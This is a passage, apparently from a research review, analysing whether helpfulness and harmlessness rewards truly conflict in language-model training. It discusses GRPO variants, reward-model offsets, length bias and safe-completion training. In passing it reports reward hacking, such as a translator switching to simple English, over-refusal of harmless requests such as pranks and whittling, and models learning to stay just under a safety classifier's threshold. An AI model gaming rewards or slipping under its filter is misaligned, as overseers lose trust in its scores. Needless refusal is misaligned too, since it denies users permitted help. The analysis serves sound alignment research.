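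The ratings came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and part of HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt and averages the ratings of several people. The HelpSteer portion has four responses per prompt, each rated by one person.

| Scores | Share between prompts, HelpSteer2 | Share between prompts, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, as observed | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Human ratings, adjusted for reliability | −0.01 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
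| Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The adjusted row allows for disagreement among raters. Random errors add variance within prompts, which makes the share between prompts look smaller than it is. To correct for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the observed share by the reliability of the ratings, which is the fraction of their variance that isn't error. This changes nothing on HelpSteer2, because the observed share is already practically zero. HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so they used reliability figures from HelpSteer2. These ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, which gives adjusted shares for HelpSteer from 0.55 down to 0.32.

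On HelpSteer, then, the reward models' scores might not vary much more between prompts than people's considered judgements would. The gap on HelpSteer2 is far too large for rating errors to explain, but the human figure may be unusually low because people rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other and may have judged them partly against each other. The slight negative correlation between the ratings of such pairs (−0.08) fits this explanation.

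Training data that leave offsets undetermined are also only part of the explanation. Three of the six reward models learned from ratings of individual responses, with a loss that penalises a wrong level, and they still had shares of 0.34 to 0.57 on HelpSteer2. To isolate the effect of the loss, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss and others to predict the ratings. The Bradley–Terry models had an average share of 0.54 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.33 and 0.45 for the rating models. The two groups also differed in settings such as the learning rate. When both used the same settings, the gap on HelpSteer2 was smaller but in the same direction. So learning only from comparisons probably does allow larger offsets, although models that learn from ratings have them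 too.

### Swapping the prompt

To find out where the levels come from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same responses again with different prompts attached.

When responses were paired with four randomly chosen wrong prompts, their scores fell by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations across the six reward models. A response scored highest with its own prompt in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected by chance. Paraphrasing the prompt moved scores by only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The scores clearly depend on whether a response fits its prompt, and they aren't very sensitive to wording. However, changing a response's prompt from one wrong prompt to another moved the score about as much as changing the response did, which is close to a direct observation of a prompt-dependent offset.

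They also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." If the levels came only from reading the prompt, the share between prompts should have fallen sharply, but it stayed between 0.44 and 0.59 on HelpSteer2. The remaining differences must come from the responses, since answers to the same question share a topic, a format and often a difficulty. On HelpSteer, however, these levels no longer matched people's judgements. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between −0.03 and 0.15, down from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts.

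Two models with similar shares may also rank the prompts quite differently. For one of the six models, the share on HelpSteer2 was 0.45 with the original prompts and 0.44 with the fixed instruction, but the prompts' average scores in the two conditions had a correlation of only 0.13. A researcher correcting for offsets therefore can't estimate them once and reuse them.

Prompt length can distort a pooled analysis in this way. When single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts were split by length, every released reward model tested scored responses to the longer half lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves. Adding more long prompts to a test set would make the responses look less helpful, even if people found them just as good.

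The levels are still worth keeping when choosing training data from many prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of HelpSteer responses with the highest scores, the average human rating of the selected responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across six models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's level before selecting lowered this average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the levels contained information about which prompts had better responses, but they don't show whether the more helpful of two responses to the same prompt is also the more harmful.

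For research on the trade-off, what matters most is the share of score variance that lies between prompts. If that share is half for both helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the pooled correlation is, by the earlier formula, the simple average of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations. A within-prompt correlation of −0.3 and a between-prompt correlation of +0.3 would then give a pooled correlation of zero. *Poolwise* doesn't report shares for models trained only on harmlessness, so one half is a guess for those models.

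### Length as a shared cause

Subtracting each prompt's average removes the offsets, but some features that vary among responses to the same prompt still affect both scores. Length is the best-studied example.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses to each prompt, correlated length with reward within each set, and averaged the correlations. The averages were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.72 for three reward models trained on different helpfulness data, and about −0.3 for a harmlessness model trained on Anthropic's data. They suggest that short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

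These figures alone could produce a negative within-prompt correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. If length is the only thing that connects the two scores, and the relations are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with length. With 0.67 and −0.3 this gives −0.20, even if neither model has learned anything about whether a particular response is useful or dangerous. (The figures come from different prompts and models, so −0.20 is only an illustration.)

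The helpfulness models' scores favoured longer responses much more strongly than their training labels did. The longer response was the preferred one in only 56% to 63% of training pairs. Singhal and colleagues used the reward model to train an assistant on one of the datasets, which asked for long explanations in answer to questions. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

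More recent reward models seem to depend less on length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37 and 0.27 for two models with 8 billion parameters, but these correlations pool different prompts and so include the offsets between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data allow a better comparison with 2023. On HelpSteer, adjusting for length removed at most 12% of the within-prompt variance in the six reward models' scores, and almost none for two of the models. A figure of 12% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Length also explained little of the variance between prompts, so it isn't the main source of the offsets.

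For harmlessness, the −0.3 from 2023 still seems to be the only published within-prompt figure. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a related correlation of 0.21 among 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, with an AI judge giving longer refusals slightly higher harm scores. The direction matches Singhal and colleagues' study, but the data pool different prompts, and 96.3% of the refusals got the safest possible score, so the correlation depends on fewer than 40 responses. One training method in the 2026 paper produced much longer refusals than a fixed refusal message did, with the same average harm score, so explaining a refusal need not make it less safe.

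A researcher can adjust for length with a partial correlation, which measures how two scores are related after removing the part of each that length predicts. With the same illustrative figures, an observed within-prompt correlation of −0.4 would weaken to −0.28.

Whether to adjust for length depends on why longer texts score higher. If a helpfulness model rewards length itself, adjusting removes an error. But a recipe for a dangerous gas is longer than a refusal because it contains the quantities and steps that make it both useful to the person asking and dangerous. Adjusting for length would then hide part of a real conflict between safety and helpfulness, just as comparing patients with the same blood pressure hid the treatment's harm. Reporting the correlation with and without the adjustment would at least show how much the adjustment changes the result.

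When long responses are penalized, other features can replace length as a way to raise the reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small assistant with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. Confident wording could well raise a helpfulness score and also affect a harmlessness score. If so, adjusting the correlation between the two scores only for length would not remove the influence of confident wording.

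## Groups of rollouts in reinforcement learning with two rewards

Reward-model scores are comparable only among responses to the same prompt. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models on mathematics, samples several rollouts of each prompt and compares their scores only with each other. When developers use GRPO with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, every training step produces the data needed to calculate the correlation between the two within each prompt.

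### How GRPO compares rollouts

For each prompt, a training step goes like this:

1. The current model produces a group of rollouts, often four or eight.
2. A reward model gives each rollout *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within a limit on how far the probabilities can move at once.

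The third step removes whatever the rollouts of a prompt have in common, including the reward model's offset for that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in spread, so the advantages for each prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The between-prompt part of the covariance is therefore zero. If we compute separate advantages for helpfulness and harmlessness, their pooled correlation is the average of the correlations within the groups. A difference in average scores between chemistry questions and poems therefore could not produce a trade-off here.

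Prompts can still affect each other in the fourth step, because every prompt changes the same network.

### Adding the two rewards

The simplest way to train on two rewards is to add them and apply GRPO to the total. The variance of the total *H* + *S*, where *H* is the helpfulness reward and *S* the harmlessness reward, is

Var(*H* + *S*) = Var(*H*) + Var(*S*) + 2 Cov(*H*, *S*)

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that because GRPO divides by the square root of this variance, a negative covariance between the rewards makes the divisor smaller and the advantages larger.

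The invented scores for the gas question and the sister prompt show the effect. On the gas question, the three responses have total rewards of 4, 7 and 5, with a variance of 2 + 0.89 − 1.33 = 1.56. On the sister prompt, the totals are 4, 5 and 4, with a variance of 1.56 + 2 − 3.33 = 0.22. A one-point lead in total reward is worth 0.8 standard deviations on the gas question and 2.1 on the sister prompt. GRPO thus magnifies small differences in the total on the prompts where the two rewards conflict most. (If the rewards were exact opposites, all the totals would be equal, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.)

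A reward that varies on a larger scale can also dominate the divisor. In one of Hu, Jing and colleagues' examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance but is only weakly correlated with the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on scale. The rollouts in a group keep the same order and relative advantages, and only the size of the group's contribution to training changes.

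The way the two rewards were combined mattered for agents that had to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. One reward was for finishing the task and the other for not doing what the attacker wanted. When there was no attack, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 65% of tasks on a separate benchmark before training, 30% after training with GRPO and 60% after training with CorrGRPO. A combined measure of usefulness and security fell from 42% to 31% with GRPO but rose to 48% with CorrGRPO. Because the two methods used the same rewards, much of the lost usefulness came from how GRPO combined them. For the other two models, the methods differed by only 3 points and 1 point on the combined measure.

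### Normalizing each reward first

A reward's scale also affects how much the model learns from it. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly the advantage correlates with each reward when GRPO adds them. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

Researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training with GRPO raised its average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The translations suggest that this was not a real trade-off between the two goals. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

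MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. With this change, the same Llama model improved slightly on both, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. An AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the GRPO version. The decline in accuracy therefore came from the unequal scales of the rewards, and improving readability did not require it.

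Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalization, and then rescale the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts. This doesn't bring back differences between prompts, because each group's advantages already average zero. For the gas question, separate normalization gives these advantages before the rescaling:

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | Sum |
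|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | −1.41 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Which products never to mix | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| A recipe with quantities | +0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

The correlation between the two rewards in this group is −0.5, but training still favours the response that is best on both.

How far the summed advantage follows each reward depends on *r*, the within-prompt correlation between them. For two rewards, Ichihara and colleagues' result for separate normalization simplifies to

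correlation of the summed advantage with either reward = √((1 + *r*)/2)

This is 0.87 when *r* is +0.5, 0.71 when *r* is 0, 0.5 on the gas question, and 0.17 on the sister prompt, where *r* is −0.94. How well two-reward training works therefore depends on how the rewards are related within prompts, not on their relation across prompts.

Separate normalization can magnify trivial differences in safety scores on benign prompts. The three responses about whittling a knife are equally harmless, but a reward model might score the instructions 2.99, the vague paragraph 3.00 and the refusal 3.01. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes these differences as large as those in helpfulness. The refusal then gets a summed advantage of +0.16 and the instructions only +0.11, so training would favour refusing to explain how to whittle. Adding the raw rewards instead would clearly favour the instructions.

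The normalized rewards can also cancel out. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three rollouts that each earn exactly one of two all-or-nothing rewards. GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero because their total rewards are equal. The researchers write that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here. That is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so each rollout's advantages still sum to zero.

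### What a conflict ratio measures

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such cancellation. The paper calls a rollout conflicting if it scores above its group's average on one reward and below average on another. The *conflict ratio* is the share of rollouts that are conflicting. An advantage of exactly zero counts as neutral.

For helpfulness and safety, the team trained models on prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with four rollouts per prompt. Two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons scored how "useful" and "harmless" each rollout was. Conflicts between the rewards persisted throughout these runs, although they sometimes faded early when the team trained models to use software tools. The team interprets the persistent conflicts as "the enduring tension between helpfulness and harmlessness".

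That reading requires a baseline, because even unrelated rewards will often disagree. Suppose that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r* within each prompt. We can draw each rollout as a random point on a plane, with every direction from the centre equally likely. One line through the centre separates rollouts that are above average in helpfulness from those below, and another line does the same for harmlessness. The angle between the lines is arccos(*r*), and the conflicting rollouts lie in the two opposite wedges between them. So

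conflict ratio = arccos(*r*) / π

which gives:

| Conflict ratio | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.95 |
| 20% | +0.81 |
| 30% | +0.59 |
| 40% | +0.31 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.31 |
| 70% | −0.59 |

If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, half of all rollouts would conflict. A ratio of 30% throughout training would mean that more helpful rollouts tend to be more harmless. Only a ratio above 50% would be evidence of a trade-off.

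Liu, Liu and colleagues plot the ratio only as curves, without stating values, and call it "non-negligible". The persistence they report is compatible with a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

They also found that the ratio was generally higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with four, and suggest that larger groups expose more varied comparisons. However, group size makes no difference in the formula, because subtracting a group's mean doesn't change the expected correlation between normal scores, even if the correlation in any one group of four is noisy. One possible explanation is that some Alpaca prompts have short, obvious answers. Four rollouts may then be identical, in which case all their advantages are zero and none counts as conflicting. Eight rollouts are less likely to all be identical.

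Real scores aren't exactly normal either. On the sister prompt, all three responses conflict, while the formula predicts 89%. On the gas question, two of the three conflict, which happens to match the formula's prediction for a correlation of −0.5. The third response to that question is the best on both scores, so even a ratio well above 50% doesn't establish a value conflict.

### Removing the conflicting rollouts

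GD²PO discards conflicting rollouts. The stricter version drops any rollout whose advantages have opposite signs, and a milder one drops those whose advantages largely cancel out. Both versions give less weight to prompts that lose many rollouts. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues) applies a similar idea to preference data, selecting samples on which the reward models agree.

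On the gas question, the strict filter would keep only the list of products never to mix, which is what a developer would want. On the sister prompt, it would drop all three responses, so the model would learn nothing about whether to help or refuse. Filtering can help a model find responses that score well on both safety and helpfulness, but it leaves out the prompts where someone has to choose between the two.

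With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, strict filtering averaged 5.70 over both scores and three test sets, compared with 5.60 for GDPO and 5.43 for GRPO. The useful and harmless scores tended to rise together during training, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between the two reward models' scores, at least at this stage of training.

Whether users got better answers is less certain, because the same reward models scored the responses in training and in testing. One test prompt asked for pranks to play on a neighbour. The model trained with strict filtering advised against pranks of any kind and suggested offering to shovel snow. Liu, Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement on GDPO's answer, which allowed safe and harmless pranks. Someone who wanted a harmless prank would probably have found GDPO's answer more helpful.

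### Gradients that mostly agree

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, looked for conflict between the changes that the rewards would make to the network. For each reward, they computed a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would increase that reward fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When the cosine is positive, a small step along either gradient increases both rewards.

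If the cosine is positive, their method partly evens out the lengths of the gradients, so that the longer one doesn't determine the joint direction. If the cosine is negative, the method *projects* the gradients, removing from each one the part that opposes the other.

Fang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps, again on Alpaca prompts with four rollouts each. They tested the full method and three versions without one or both components:

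| Version | Useful | Harmless | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 34–66 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Conflicting updates, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.589 | 6.904 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 19.1% |
| No evening out | 5.212 | 6.710 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| No projection | 5.563 | 6.859 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| Neither | 5.193 | 6.695 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |

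The average cosine was positive for every version in every stage. Two of the four versions never had a conflict, and no version had one in the first two thirds of training. Over the whole run, the full method projected the gradients in 6.5% of updates.

Among the existing methods tested, GDPO scored highest on usefulness (5.174) and GD²PO scored highest on harmlessness (6.458). The full method beat both scores by more than 0.4 points, but resolving conflicts between the rewards contributed little to this gain. Removing projection, the step that resolves conflicts, lowered usefulness by 0.03 and harmlessness by 0.05. Removing the step that evens out the gradients lowered them by 0.38 and 0.19. GD²PO's filter also helped little, as GD²PO scored only 0.02 higher than GDPO on harmlessness and slightly lower on usefulness. If conflict between the rewards had been the main obstacle, removing it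 should have made a larger difference.

The conflicts appeared late in training, and only in the two versions whose rewards had by then risen well above the others'. We would expect this if a model first finds improvements that serve both goals, then approaches a frontier where fewer remain. But a model that has begun to exploit quirks of its two reward models could show the same pattern, so the late conflicts are only weak evidence about the values themselves.

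The gain in harmlessness also came mostly from low-risk prompts. The gain over the best existing method on each test set was 0.76 on ordinary Alpaca instructions, 0.54 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts and 0.03 on the riskier PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The existing methods all scored about 6.94 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which may have left little room for improvement. Still, a higher harmlessness score on ordinary instructions is hard to interpret, as it was for the answers about cooking squash.

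### Why the two findings are compatible

Persistent conflicts among rollouts and mostly agreeing gradients could describe the same data. Each reward's gradient is roughly the sum, over rollouts, of the rollout's advantage times the direction that would make that rollout more likely. If these directions were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the two gradients would equal the correlation between the two sets of advantages. ORPG's cosines of 0.66 and 0.58 would then correspond to conflict ratios of 27% and 30%. Ratios that high could be called persistent and non-negligible, even though the rewards mostly agreed.

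The assumption is crude because the directions surely overlap. For example, many rollouts become more likely if the model writes longer answers. The comparison is reasonable because the two studies use similar Alpaca prompts and group sizes, but only GD²PO's unpublished ratios could confirm it.

Fang and colleagues computed each gradient over a whole minibatch of prompts, which can also hide conflicts within single prompts. Suppose the two rewards' gradients are identical on nine prompts and exactly opposite on a tenth, and all have the same size. If gradients from different prompts are at right angles to each other, the overall cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the nine agreeing prompts all push in one direction and the tenth pushes at right angles to them, the cosine is 0.98. A positive cosine over a minibatch therefore doesn't rule out a complete conflict on some of its prompts. GRPO removes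 the differences between prompts' average rewards, but summing the gradients still combines the prompts.

A negative cosine is just as ambiguous if the gradients come from different prompts. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes a safety gradient from harmful prompts only and a utility gradient from general benchmark questions. It measures their conflict in each attention head, a small component of the network, as (1 − cosine)/2, which, like the conflict ratio, is 0.5 when the two are unrelated. A high value means that learning to refuse harmful requests would interfere with answering other questions. This is a conflict between prompts, as in the crude model that reacted only to the word "knife".

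In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the cosine between the gradient for a user's training data and the gradient for safety stayed negative throughout. But a quarter of the user's data was harmful, and training on harmful examples would presumably conflict with safety even if training on ordinary helpful ones did not.

### Borderline and harmful prompts

The same measurements are missing for prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness might really conflict. GD²PO and ORPG both trained on Alpaca's instructions, so their conflict ratios and cosines describe mostly benign prompts. They tested their models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but with only one response per prompt.

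Running GRPO on harmful prompts isn't enough, because the rollouts of a prompt also have to differ in safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful prompts with a reward that was either safe or unsafe. Half of the groups of eight rollouts were entirely unsafe. All the advantages in such a group are zero, and the correlation between safety and helpfulness is undefined. If each rollout is safe with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* contains both kinds is

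1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99% when *p* is 0.5, but 34% when *p* is 0.05 and 8% when *p* is 0.01. Mixed groups are rare both for a model that nearly always refuses and for one that nearly always complies. The most informative prompts are therefore those the model answers safely on some attempts and unsafely on others.

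A harmlessness score with more levels would still vary within a group whose responses are all unsafe. But the correlation would describe differences among bad responses, and training would reward the least bad one, much as it did with Anthropic's red-teaming data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead give the model a safe reference response to learn from.

Many developers also avoid applying both rewards to the same prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use different rewards for harmful and benign prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a similar design, with a safety reward for harmful prompts and a task-completion reward for harmless and ambiguous ones. In its experiments, this split worked better than a single preference reward for all prompts. Splitting the rewards may well be a good way to train a model, but like HH-RLHF, it leaves no prompt on which to compare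 them.

Developers who score every rollout for both safety and helpfulness already have nearly all the data they need to measure the trade-off within prompts. They could sort the prompts into benign, borderline and harmful, then report for each type the within-prompt correlation, the conflict ratio and the share of groups with no variation in safety. They would also have to compute the gradient cosine for individual prompts, at least on a sample. OpenAI's safe-completion training would be a good place to start, since Yuan and colleagues score each response to a safety-related prompt on both goals.

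## Refusals and safe-completions: how the available responses change the correlation

If a model either flatly refuses a risky request or complies in full, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores on that request will have a correlation of −1, because the refusal is safer and the full answer is more helpful. The correlation is the same whether the model refuses 5% of the time or 95%.

Now add a partial answer, which leaves out the dangerous details but is still useful. Suppose that a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, a full answer scores 4 and 1, and a partial answer scores 3 and 3. The correlation among a model's rollouts then depends on how often it gives each one:

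| Refusals | Partial answers | Full answers | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.7 | 2.3 | −0.76 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.52 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 3.1 | 2.8 | −1 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | undefined |

Every row uses the same request. In the fourth row, partial answers have replaced the model's last refusals, so the model is more helpful than in the third row and no less safe. Yet the correlation drops back to −1, because only two kinds of response are left. A developer who used the within-prompt correlation to track progress would think the model had got worse.

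The correlation can also be positive. It would be +1 if the model gave only partial answers and vague, unsafe ones that scored 2 and 1. Such vague responses exist, since the high-level answers that Uppaal and colleagues studied were less helpful than direct ones and no safer.

Real models can give safe responses to some wordings of a request and unsafe responses to others. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, 53% of these sets of five got only safe responses, 21% only unsafe ones, and 25% some of each.

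### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a prompt was acceptable, then comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show this failing on two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full but refused the second, which sounded slightly more suspicious, in a single sentence. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even on the first prompt, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to set up the calculation without numbers.

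The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about OpenAI's written safety policy and then choose one of three kinds of response. These are a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*). The reward is their product:

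*r* = *h* · *s*

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward. Indirect help, such as a useful alternative, also raises the helpfulness score, *h*.

These invented scores show why the rewards are multiplied. A full but dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a flat refusal *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a good redirection *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Their products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Adding the scores would instead give 1, 1.1 and 1.6, so the dangerous answer would be rewarded almost as much as the refusal.

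Multiplying the two scores still lets a response trade some safety for helpfulness near the boundary. Borderline violations get intermediate safety scores, so a full answer with *s* = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the redirection.

The product is also unsuitable for measuring the trade-off. Uppaal and colleagues report a similar product, which they call utility, with safety scored as either 0 or 1. Every unsafe response has a utility of zero, so a safe response can never have lower utility than an unsafe one. This scoring builds in a positive correlation between utility and safety, much as a choice between refusing and complying builds in a negative one.

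OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. It used to instruct the model to refuse if a prompt seemed to seek advice or instructions for a crime. It now instructs the model to consider whether its response would make the crime materially easier. The model can now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but it should still refuse to give even general information to someone who announces a plan to blow up a building. The range of acceptable responses therefore depends on the developer's rules as well as the model's abilities.

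### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the controlled pair differed only in safety training, while those in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the refusal-trained one. "Dual-use" requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4.

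| User's apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, production pair | Helpfulness, production pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

These results are good evidence that the refusal-trained models were not on the Pareto frontier, since different training improved one score without lowering the other. They are weaker evidence about the correlation between the scores, because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over responses that their grader rated safe. Safety doesn't vary among those responses, so the averages can't show whether the more helpful responses were also less safe.

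Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

Human reviewers agreed with the automatic graders. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. For the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins. These figures combine all three kinds of intent, so they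 don't show how much the reviewers valued a redirection when the user clearly wanted to commit a crime.

### Does the prompt set a ceiling?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that a request with a single harmful purpose restricts how well any response can score on both safety and helpfulness. They say that collecting more responses doesn't help.

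They first had a model answer each prompt from SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky questions, 16, 32 or 64 times. Over 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and this share did not fall with more responses per prompt. They then trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of such responses, preferring the best safe response to the worst unsafe one. They measured the trained model's harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and its helpfulness on AlpacaEval.

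| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47% | 50% |
| Safety only | 90% | 36% |
| Helpfulness only | 30% | 68% |
| One goal after the other, 16 to 64 rollouts | 97.5% to 99.8% | 34% to 46% |
| Both goals together, 16 to 64 rollouts | 99.4% to 99.6% | 53% to 54% |

The very high safety figures and the 30% of unhelpful responses therefore come from different experiments on different prompts. AlpacaEval consists largely of ordinary questions, such as why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving. A limit on how helpful a safe answer about bombs can be doesn't explain why answers to these questions got worse. That loss more likely comes from one policy serving many prompts, as with Anthropic's early assistants that recommended therapy to displeased users. When the team trained on both goals together, both scores rose above the starting model's.

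The sampling result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 30% of a model's responses are useless, we should expect 30% to be useless whether we sample 16 or 64. More sampling can improve only the best response found. If a model gives an excellent response with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For *p* = 1%, this is 15% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64, but for *p* = 0.1% it is only 6% with 64. Huang, Lin and colleagues report that the upper limit on helpfulness did not rise either. That could mean no better response exists, or that this model almost never gives one.

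OpenAI's controlled experiment can help separate these explanations because it kept the prompts fixed and changed the training. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point while safety stayed similar, so the prompts alone did not determine the refusal-trained model's scores. But the two teams scored helpfulness differently. Huang, Lin and colleagues told their judge to ignore danger and score only how well a response fulfilled the request. Under this rule, instructions for a crime could get full marks, while an offer of safer alternatives would get few. Such an offer gets 2 or 3 points out of 4 under OpenAI's rubric, so much of OpenAI's gain on malicious prompts could disappear under the stricter rule.

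For openly malicious requests, the claim of a ceiling is probably right if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. It is much less convincing for ambiguous requests. Uppaal and colleagues found that when a model answered both the benign and ambiguous versions of a task safely, the ambiguous version's utility was only 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. These may have been the easier tasks, but the result shows that a safe answer to an ambiguous request can be nearly as useful as an answer to a benign one.

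Models can also answer unsafely even when they can identify that a safe answer is needed. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a constrained answer or a refusal. On those prompts, it had failed to give the kind of response it could identify as appropriate, and better training could fix that.

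Huang, Lin and colleagues address this by adding a benign request to each harmful prompt. For example, a user might ask how to get a legally parked car towed and then ask about cognitive behavioural therapy. The model can then refuse the harmful request and answer the benign one. When the team used 5,856 such prompts in place of the original safety data, the Llama model gave harmless responses 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The existing method that did best on average scored 94.0% and 70.1%.

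This is a useful way to teach a model to refuse only what it needs to, but it doesn't remove the conflict in the original request. Suppose each half counts equally towards helpfulness, and a response is harmful if it explains how to get the car towed. Refusing both halves would then score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, answering only the therapy question would score 0.5 and 1, and answering both would score 1 and 0. The correlation between the two scores is −0.87, compared with −1 for the harmful half alone, and answering both halves is still the most helpful response.

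### Training a model to suit its filter

Many companies also run a *safety classifier* on their model's output. It estimates the probability that a response is unsafe and blocks the response if the probability is above a threshold. Ball and Haupt (2026) point out in *Don't Walk the Line* that these classifiers make most of their mistakes near the threshold. A model trained only to avoid being blocked may learn to produce responses that fall just below the threshold.

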